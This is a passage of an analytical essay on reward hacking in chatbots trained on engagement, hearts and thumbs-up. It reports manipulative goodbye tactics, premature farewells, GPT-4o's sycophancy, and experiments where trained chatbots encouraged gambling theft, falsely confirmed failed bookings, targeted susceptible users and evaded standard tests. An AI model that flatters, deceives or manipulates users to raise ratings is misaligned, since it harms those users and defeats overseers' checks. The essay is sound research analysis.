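| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Complains that she is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Pleads with her not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

All five tactics increased all three measures. The strongest was the hint "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It led to about 15 times as many messages as the neutral farewell, which the paper describes as an increase of up to 14 times. The ratio is so large partly because people sent almost nothing after a neutral farewell. The hint added between three and four short messages and less than a minute and a half of conversation. Its effect on the number of messages was 1.31 standard deviations, which is very large for a single sentence, compared with between 0.43 and 0.67 for the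 other tactics.

De Freitas and colleagues also asked participants how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped to explain why the hint worked, and anger helped to explain the extra messages and words for every tactic. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects. These findings rest on correlations between feelings and behaviour, so they are weaker evidence than the results from random assignment. Guilt might also matter more to someone who has talked to the same character for a year than to someone who met it 15 minutes ago.

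The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written again after one of the tactics. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that she was leaving, and in over 40 per cent she replied politely, often softening her language to avoid offending the chatbot. A label that records only whether the user wrote again counts all of these replies, including "let me go", as successes.

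A second experiment, with 1,160 people, repeated the strongest tactic after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation, and it worked equally well at both lengths. Curiosity was about 68 on a 100-point scale after the tactic, compared with about 51 after a neutral farewell. Expected enjoyment was about 57 with either farewell.

Rewarding return visits may discourage only the clumsy tactics. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people a short exchange from an imaginary app and asked whether they would stop using it. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop averaged 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the plea and 74 after the grab. After the hint it averaged 43, about the same as after the neutral farewell, even though people rated the hint as more manipulative. If actual users behave as these people said they would, a company that trained on both conversation length and return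 visits would drop the plea and keep the hint.

None of this shows that engagement training caused the tactics. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from optimisation, from the developers' instructions to the model, or from fine-tuning with unintended effects. A character could also have learned clinging farewells from romantic fiction, or been written that way by a user. Chai had the lowest rate of these tactics among the five companies in the audit, even though it is the only one with a published account of selecting replies to prolong conversations. Its system may have changed a good deal between 2023 and the audit, however. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare the same chatbot's farewells before and after engagement training.

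The experiment does show that engagement training would favour these tactics if they appeared among a chatbot's replies. As an invented example, suppose a hint makes up 1 per cent of the chatbot's replies to a goodbye. A reward model correctly gives the hint a 90 per cent chance of getting an answer, compared with 10 per cent for a plain farewell, which lets the user go. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 0.2$, training multiplies the odds of the hint by $e^4$, or about 55, raising its share of the replies to 36 per cent.

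### People who rely on chatbots for support

For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the United States who already used general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for emotional support. Eight also kept a diary for four weeks. Several complained that conversations were hard to end. One said the chatbot "won't let you have the last word". Another told it to stop asking questions, and it still replied, saying that it would not bother her. A third noticed that every chat ended with a series of questions and compared this to social media.

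More conversation did not always help participants. One said that the chatbot's constant questions had made her "spiral worse", and that a talk with a human therapist resolved what the chatbot had amplified. Another thought the chatbot had encouraged her to dissect situations she could have moved on from much sooner. Sessions recorded in the diaries lasted from 15 minutes to four hours, sometimes with the chatbot open in the background while the person cooked or worked. A man who had built a romantic companion and regularly talked to it for hours described something like withdrawal when he cut back.

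The same people described benefits that any measure of welfare would have to count. They could get an answer at any hour, express their feelings without being judged, and avoid burdening friends. Many had lost access to therapy or could not afford it, and one had been quoted $200. They often knew that the chatbot flattered them, and some had written instructions telling it to stop, but they kept using it because they had few alternatives.

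These interviews can show that such experiences occur, but not how common they are. The sample was small and self-selected, and Vecchione and colleagues say they began with the view that existing AI rules were inadequate. They also attribute the chatbots' behaviour to companies' pursuit of engagement, but interviews with users cannot establish that cause. One participant's account was not independent of earlier research, because they had become wary of companion apps after learning about manipulation in the apps' goodbyes.

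The participants' lack of alternatives also affects how to interpret return visits. In the simplified model above, $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could do with her time. Someone with no therapist and few friends to call may have a low $W$, so she can benefit from a conversation that would waste another person's evening. But she will also tolerate many more worthless exchanges. If $W$ is 0.2 instead of 1 and the chance that she continues on impulse is 0.99, her conversations average 109 exchanges, of which 99 are worthless, and she is still better off returning than staying away. The people with the fewest alternatives may therefore have the highest retention, even when the chatbot serves them badly.

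## Rewarding hearts and thumbs-up

Hearts and thumbs-up are easier to interpret than conversation length, because users give them deliberately to show approval, whereas a user who writes back may only be trying to end the conversation. But these reactions are rare, and the people who give them are not typical of chatbot users.

On Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, a user has to press and hold a reply and then pick the heart. About one reply in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations where people bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing. Users often give a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation.

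Feedback buttons attract a different selection of users. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) says people leave feedback because something delighted them or, far more often, because something broke. The paper cites a deployed system whose feedback put its quality at 34 per cent when the true figure was 83 per cent. To produce that gap, users would have to be about nine and a half times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one. Hearts have a different bias because they have no negative counterpart, so delighted users show up in the log while annoyed users look the same as indifferent ones.

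A few enthusiasts can therefore have a large effect on training. Suppose 5 per cent of users give 80 per cent of all hearts. If a bubblier tone leads these users to give 50 per cent more hearts and everyone else to give 50 per cent fewer, the total rises by 30 per cent, even though the new tone suits 95 per cent of users less well.

### Predicting who will tap the heart

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they are unambiguous and partly because they correlate with return visits. Users whose rate of giving hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in days 8 to 14. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds. The analysis controlled for first-day use, but someone who already likes a chatbot will both tap hearts and come back, so the correlation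 does not show that training a chatbot to earn more hearts will keep more users. Han and colleagues report no retention figures for the chatbots they trained this way.

The reward model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained on a million replies. Given one reply that received a heart and one that did not, it scored the first higher about 85 per cent of the time. The two replies usually come from different conversations, so part of this accuracy may come from recognising the kind of conversation, as with Nie and colleagues' reward models, rather than from distinguishing between replies to the same message.

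Han and colleagues examined part of this problem using a public dataset in which annotators had compared pairs of replies. They kept only one reply from each pair, labelled it as accepted or rejected, and trained a reward model on these separate labels. This model was only about 3 per cent less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the pairs. The result is encouraging, but the labels still came from annotators who had compared two replies, which a user tapping a heart does not do.

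The reward model was much better at comparing whole chatbots. The researchers took ten versions of Meta's assistant, scored each one's replies to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the average scores with changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, a 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still high. However, Meta had not trained any of the ten directly to earn hearts, so the correlation shows only that the score was a good guide before optimisation.

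Han and colleagues recommend using the score to block releases that users would like less, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and they thought it would mainly measure positive tone if used alone.

### Three versions of Meta's assistant

To test the effect of training on hearts, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Training repeatedly picked the best of four drafts and included a KL penalty. Meta then randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version received at least a million prompts.

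| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts (95% interval) | – | +9.7% (0.7 to 18.7) | +28% (18.7 to 37.4) |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
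| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent rise is clearly more than chance. The 9.7 per cent rise is less certain than its interval suggests, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, and one user can send many prompts and give many hearts. The largest gains came in role play, relationship support and casual chat, where hearts were already common.

The visible change was mostly in tone. Replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. When a user thanked the assistant, for example, the version without a heart reward wished her a wonderful rest of the day, while a version trained on hearts wished her a blessed day filled with joy, love and positivity.

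The reward model was roughly right about what users would do. Its average score rose by 18 and 33 per cent in the two versions, and both figures lie within the intervals for the rise in real hearts. Because users did give more hearts, the reward hacking in this case came from the gap between hearts and quality, which a more accurate reward model would not have closed.

The proxy for quality was a helpfulness score from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices. Han and colleagues report declines of 4 and 16 per cent in this score. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would change the percentages but none of the model's predictions. The differences between scores are meaningful. If the reported scores are on the model's original scale, the gap of 0.25 for the version with the highest heart weight means that annotators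 would prefer the reply from the version without a heart reward about 56 per cent of the time, and the gap of 0.07 means they would prefer it about 52 per cent of the time. The version without a heart reward was trained only on helpfulness and safety, so part of each gap may be helpfulness that the other versions never gained.

Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions trained on hearts. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, and the reward model had learned to score refusals lower. Filtering such cases out of its training data made little difference, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. This only partly worked, although tripling the weight on hearts did not raise violations further.

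### Why the chatbot said goodbye

The clearest case of reward hacking was ending conversations before the user had finished. The version with the highest heart weight sometimes said "bye" repeatedly, most often when a message was unclear. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the assistant said goodbye each time. In another conversation, a user greeted the assistant, and the higher-scoring reply was that it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions also ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the version without a heart reward.

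In the reward model's training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. This could happen even if the word had no effect on whether users gave hearts, as an invented example shows. Suppose one user message in 50 is a goodbye, and users give hearts to 0.22 per cent of the replies that follow one, whatever those replies say, and to 0.1 per cent of all other replies. The chatbot answers 30 per cent of goodbyes with "bye" and otherwise uses the word once in a thousand replies. About 0.7 per cent of all replies then contain "bye", and they get hearts at about twice the average rate because most of them follow a goodbye.

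A reward model that interpreted every conversation perfectly would credit the user's goodbye and give the word no value. A model that relies even slightly on the word will reward it in other conversations too, which is a case of causal Goodhart. Gibberish or a bare "ok" gives the reward model little else to use, which would explain why the repeated farewells appeared in response to those messages.

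Some users may like an affectionate farewell for its own sake, but farewells explain little of the overall gain in hearts. Even if every added "bye" earned hearts at twice the average rate, the increase from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent of replies would raise the total by only about 2 per cent, while Meta measured a 28 per cent rise. Most of that rise must have come from other changes, probably the warmer tone. A developer who removed the farewells would therefore keep nearly all the extra hearts, and also the other changes that produced them.

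A reward for longer conversations would discourage these farewells, so combining it with the reward for hearts might eliminate them. The combination would not discourage flattery, which can earn both a heart and another message.

Han and colleagues suggest that later work optimise for hearts only among replies that already score highly for helpfulness. In their own experiment, they instead tried several weights for the heart reward and chose a lower one. The version with a weight of 0.1 did not repeat its farewells, although it said "bye" almost three times as often as the version without a heart reward.

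### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it because it was too sycophantic. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

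In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), OpenAI writes that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A reward for cheerfulness would have discouraged some of this, but a chatbot that has learned to take the user's side will agree with users when they are angry as readily as when they are proud.

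The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from ChatGPT users, along with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It does not say what the primary signal was or how much weight it gave the thumbs. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs as one of the signals it uses to teach its models how to behave, so it is unclear how the new reward differed from earlier practice.

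OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It writes that each change may have played a part and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. In the first post, OpenAI writes more bluntly that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither post reports the direct test, which would be to remove the thumbs reward and leave everything else in place.

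OpenAI suggested that the changes were harmless separately but harmful together, which is plausible given the exponential formula for penalised training. Suppose a candid reply earns 0.2 more reward than a flattering one, the starting policy is equally likely to give either, and $\beta = 0.05$. Suppose also that three planned changes each narrow the reward gap by 0.08. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values.

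| Changes included | Reward gap in favour of candour | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 2% |
| Any one | 0.12 | 8% |
| Any two | 0.04 | 31% |
| All three | −0.04 | 69% |

If a company tested each change separately, the increase in flattery would be modest and the company might not notice it. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, but it also evaluates the combined model. In this case, those evaluations did not stop the release.

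The new model generally did well in automated tests of chat performance and personality, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and sycophancy was not on their checklist. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy either. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, a decision it now calls wrong.

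In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful and tested those on users. Users preferred the replies from the winner, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Before the release, employees set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss HH's sycophancy. This suggests that OpenAI had a more specific warning than its own post describes.

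HH therefore did well on both approval and return visits, and it did not hurry people out the way Meta's assistant had learned to do from training on hearts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report the conclusion that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, which is firmer than what the company published about the cause. Since this too comes from people at OpenAI, it adds detail to the company's explanation but does not test it independently.

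The public reaction to the update is no more representative of users than the thumbs ratings were. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the update, while the people in the A/B test had liked it. One user jokingly asked whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. People who post such examples are especially alert to flattery, and other users may not have noticed or minded it. OpenAI has not published a measurement of how sycophantic HH was, so the case for calling this reward hacking rests mainly on the company's own judgement that approval rose while the quality of the replies fell.

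The rollback also did not remove the problem. OpenAI restored a late-March version, known internally as GG, because an older one would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had already described the last couple of updates, which included GG, as too sycophantic. In August 2025, OpenAI made the less validating GPT-5 the default, and some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend.

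### How people rate advice that takes their side

Experiments can separate the effect of flattery on ratings from the effects of other changes in a product update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* (2026) added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 people.

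They first compared 11 language models with people. Across three sets of prompts, the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. One set came from a Reddit forum where members describe a conflict and others vote on who was at fault. In 2,000 cases where the forum had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average.

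In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the live-chat experiment, they described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how participants whose behaviour was affirmed differed from those whose behaviour was criticised. The last two rows are in points on a seven-point scale.

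| | Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

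Participants preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise or put things right. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirming ones. Many described the affirming chatbots as objective or fair.

The preference is modest, but training can amplify even a small advantage. If ratings in the live chats were roughly normally distributed, then about 59 per cent of the time someone who had received affirmation would give a higher rating for quality than someone who had received criticism.

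Affirmation affected how right people felt and how willing they were to repair the conflict, but a warm, humanlike tone made no significant difference to either. A developer who noticed that approval training had made a chatbot bubbly could tone down its style without reducing the affirmation, which is more harmful.

Whether less willingness to apologise is a bad outcome depends on who was at fault. Reddit users had judged the participant's side to be wrong in the imagined conflicts, but no outsiders had judged the real conflicts, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as affirmation. Part of the difference in ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of criticism. All the participants lived in the United States, so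 people elsewhere might react differently.

Ratings from a deployed chatbot show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, made by Anthropic, where several of them work. They looked for conversations that might lead users to believe false things, adopt judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word, and a few users later regretted this, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

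Severe cases were rare, with the most common type appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The comparison is also observational, and people who bring personal troubles to a chatbot may be more inclined to give a thumbs-up for other reasons. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide. If so, the thumbs-up would accurately reflect what these users want, and the question would be whether a chatbot should provide it.

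### How much sycophancy comes from approval training

Cheng and colleagues compared replies but did not train a chatbot on the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when such training would increase agreement with the user. The condition follows from the exponential formula. Let $a$ be the share of the starting policy's replies that agree with the user, and let $\bar R_{\text{agree}}$ and $\bar R_{\text{disagree}}$ be the average rewards of replies that do and do not agree. As the penalty $\beta$ comes down from a very high value, and $1/\beta$ rises from zero, the share of agreeing replies begins to change at the rate

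$$\frac{da}{d(1/\beta)} = a(1-a)\,\big(\bar R_{\text{agree}} - \bar R_{\text{disagree}}\big).$$

If half of the chatbot's replies agree with the user, and those replies earn 0.05 more reward on average than the ones that disagree, training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the share that agree to about 62 per cent. If disagreement earns more, the same training makes the chatbot less sycophantic. The effect is largest when the starting policy agrees about half the time, and disappears if it always or never agrees.

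Studies of annotators' preferences suggest that the sign of this gap varies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of people's choices between replies. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and validation often had its largest advantages where agreeing with the user was appropriate. People's preference for flattery depended on the subject, whether the user's claim was valid, how open the user was and how the researchers had collected the choices.

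In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Zehr (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open language models at each major stage of training. Much of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which increased it in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. A chatbot that flatters its users may therefore have learned this mostly from the text and example conversations it imitated.

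These results count against treating every sycophantic chatbot as a product of approval training. They are weaker evidence about the GPT-4o update, because the open models did not learn from ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, and users rating advice about their own lives have more reason to favour agreement than paid annotators rating advice to strangers. OpenAI's account could also be true even if thumbs ratings were not the original source of sycophancy. If the primary reward had been suppressing an existing tendency, weakening that reward would have been enough to make the model more sycophantic.

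### The case for training on users' reactions

The judgement of paid annotators, the main alternative to users' reactions, is also a proxy. Annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, and Han and colleagues argue that their priorities may not match those of the chatbot's intended users. If a user asks for a poem for her sister, an annotator can check whether the poem follows the instructions, but only the user knows whether her sister would like it.

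Part of the drop in helpfulness that Meta found as hearts rose could therefore reflect a difference in taste between annotators and users, because the helpfulness score was based on annotators' preferences. An annotator may find a cheerful reply gushing when it is just what a lonely user wanted. But a difference in taste does not justify saying goodbye to a user who has just said hello.

Automated judges can also undervalue what users contribute. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that language models resolved 9 to 32 per cent more cases when they could use users' feedback. Yet in pairwise comparisons, another language model often favoured the versions produced without it. The experiment used feedback to fix particular problems, and such feedback is more informative than a heart or thumbs-up, which shows only that the user was pleased. The experiment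 therefore supports learning from users, but not treating their approval as the goal.

Negative reactions are probably safer to learn from than positive ones. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer can look for the mistake. A thumbs-up may mean that the answer was right, that it was kind, or that the user was in a good mood. However, users also give a thumbs-down to unwelcome truths and justified refusals.

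Asking users to choose between two replies to the same message avoids the biases that come from the subject or the user's mood, but users can still choose the more flattering reply. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI used millions of these comparisons a day to train GPT-4o, which helps explain why people liked it so much. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on such signals showed little improvement in the company's tests of science and reasoning. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which also draws on the Journal's reporting, describes a December 2025 memo in which Altman still called for "better use of user signals".

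## Raising the score by changing the user

Users rate a reply after reading it, so any change it makes to their mood, beliefs or wishes affects the rating. A chatbot can therefore raise its score either by meeting the standards users arrived with or by changing those standards. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed a mild form of the second, in which people became surer that they were right after talking to an affirming chatbot and also rated it more highly.

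### How influence enters the reward

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover people who change. Let $x_t$ be the conversation before the chatbot's reply $y_t$. Let $\theta_t$ stand for everything about the user that affects how she evaluates a reply, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Over a conversation of $H$ replies, the total reward, or return, is

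$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(x_t, y_t), \qquad (x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\,\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, y_t),$$

where $T$ gives the probabilities of what happens next. Each reply earns a reward at once and steers the conversation. It can also change $\theta_{t+1}$, and with it the standard that applies to every later reply. The usual model has a single fixed $R$, so it leaves this last effect out. Training that maximises $G$ makes no distinction between a higher total from better replies and a higher total from a user who has become easier to please.

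In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first exposure gives a reward of −100. But it makes him a believer, and he values each later exposure at 100. If doing nothing gives a reward of zero, the total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and 100 after three. The system therefore gets more reward from converting Bob than from doing nothing if the interaction lasts more than two steps.

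More generally, a change that lowers the reward by $C$ in the first exchange and raises it by $g$ in each later one increases the total reward over $H$ exchanges when $(H-1)g > C$. A change that loses 5 points at first and adds only 0.1 per later reply makes up the loss after 50 such replies, which a regular user of a companion app may receive within a few days. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple case in which the user has two possible states and cannot return from the second to the first. If the long-run average reward is higher with the change than without it, influencing the user becomes optimal once the interaction is long enough.

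As with other reward hacking, the chatbot does not have to intend any of this. It can happen whenever some replies make users more pliable or more dependent and higher scores follow. The influence may also be welcome. Carroll and colleagues count as influence any departure from how the user would have developed had the system done nothing, which includes a tutor giving a pupil a taste for algebra.

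### Single replies and whole conversations

Training on single replies weakens the incentive to influence users, because the chatbot gets no credit for the later rewards that make changing a user worthwhile. It also cannot learn a strategy that takes ten turns to carry out. Meta's character team optimises only the next reply, which should give some protection.

The protection is incomplete because a single reply can change the user before she rates it. The reward is then closer to $R_{\theta_{t+1}}(x_t, y_t)$ than to $R_{\theta_t}(x_t, y_t)$. If Bob rates the first dose after his conversion, it already scores 100.

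Training can also reward slow influence on the user, even if it adjusts one reply at a time, when the label depends on what the user does later. If Chai's label for continued conversation required 50 further messages instead of one, or if a label recorded whether the user returned the next day, a reply's score would reflect its effect on the user in the meantime.

Looking only one step ahead removes some harmful ways of influencing users but can encourage others, because it ignores their later effects. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users trust later recommendations less. A recommender trained on the next click will always choose clickbait, while one trained over a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. They note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

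### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings. They used a language model to generate roughly 128,000 opening situations.

| Setting | What the user brings | Turns | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
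| Therapy talk | A harmful urge, such as gambling or violence, and a wish for approval | 1 | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | A request for a ticket or reservation, which the booking tool fails to make | 2 | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Uncertainty about a risky step, such as trying smoking | 2 | To leave out the risks |
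| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's politics | 1 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. This simulated user was very bad at giving an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the researchers derived them from the ratings. The top-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They ranked two-turn conversations by average rating and counted every reply in a top conversation as good, so an opening reply could earn credit for what it led the user to do next.

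They trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies labelled good more probable and replies labelled bad less probable. The usual training compares two replies to the same message, but KTO can use ratings of single replies, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and they repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

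The original chatbot rarely behaved harmfully outside some of the action-advice conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. The chatbot also learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. The researchers found similar increases in harmful behaviour with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

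Only some of these behaviours change the user. In the therapy and political settings, the simulated users wanted agreement from the start, and the chatbot supplied it. A false booking confirmation pleases the user only by making her wrongly believe she has a ticket. Action advice comes closest to the return formula. The chatbot's first reply makes a risky step more likely, the user takes it and has a good time, and her good mood raises the next rating. But the researchers had arranged for the risky step to go well, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They call the behaviours "feedback gaming" because most of them exploit flaws in how users give ratings rather than alter the users' preferences.

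The experiment also does not support the prediction that longer conversations make the problem worse. When Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten turns, the training was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training on one or two turns. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect better methods to find more effective manipulation, but they have not shown that.

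They also had one trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified encouraging a harmful habit as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive her for her supposed benefit. This does not necessarily show intent, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer. The researchers suggest that training had taught the chatbot to justify whatever had earned high ratings.

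### Singling out a susceptible minority

Most people who ask for help with a gambling habit would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which susceptible users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their harmful habits and the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' habits while treating everyone else appropriately.

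The chatbot could identify susceptible users because each conversation came with a short profile of the user. These profiles described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart gains from exploiting the susceptible users, however few they are. In the exponential formula for penalised training, the best policy for a conversation depends on the rewards in that conversation, not on how common such conversations are.

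Even an imperfect cue to which users are susceptible can be enough for encouragement to raise the average rating. Suppose, for example, that encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 6. Encouraging everyone raises the average only if more than 60 per cent of users are susceptible. Now suppose that only 2 per cent are susceptible, and that 90 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the others use a certain phrase. About 65 per cent of the users who use the phrase are then susceptible, so encouraging only those who use it raises the average rating.

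An obvious objection is that the researchers had practically labelled the victims. They addressed it with further tests in which half of the users were susceptible:

- With no profile, but clear hints in the user's message, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- With only faint hints, it had trouble telling users apart in one turn but not in two.
- With identical opening messages, it had to rely on how the user responded. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of conversations with others.
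- With profiles that differed only in favourite colour, it learned to exploit users who liked red, again faster than when the profile called them gullible.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" made the chatbot more careful. The results show that the cue can be arbitrary, but they do not show that a chatbot would detect a faint cue given by only 2 per cent of users.

A real minority of susceptible users would also be harder to learn from than the simulated users, who reliably rewarded encouragement. Real people are inconsistent and seldom rate anything. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand replies, a million replies would bring only about 20 hearts from a group making up 2 per cent of users, if they used the chatbot and gave hearts as often as everyone else. Large companies have far more than a million replies, but most of the group's hearts would have nothing to do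 with harmful advice.

The researchers answer the broader complaint about simulated users by arguing that their simulation has to be realistic only for some small group, not for most people. It is easy to believe that a few users would reward a chatbot for approving of a bad habit. That makes the danger plausible but does not show how often it occurs. The researchers did not test the behaviour on people, partly because encouraging real users to drink or gamble could be unethical. They also observe that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things come from platforms known to train on user feedback, but a few cases cannot show that the training was responsible.

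### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour. First, they mixed examples from two public safety datasets into each round of training. This was not very effective, even when safety data made up as much as 75 per cent of the total. The safety examples presumably taught the chatbot little about the conversations in which harmful replies earned high ratings.

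They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot learned from them. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In therapy conversations and political questions, the judge caught most harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that passed.

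In the booking setting, filtering replaced one form of deception with another. The judge removed false confirmations, so the chatbot stopped claiming success and learned to discourage users from booking instead. For example, it asked one user whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Discouragement is harder to catch because any single remark about the weather could be sincere. Users may also never realise that the chatbot put them off a trip, whereas they would eventually discover a missing ticket.

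The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, even when every user in training had been susceptible. When only 2 per cent were susceptible, there was no difference. The tests did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Adding safety data improved the test results, but the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations mostly remained, so a developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the problem was solved.

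### Which version of the user should judge?

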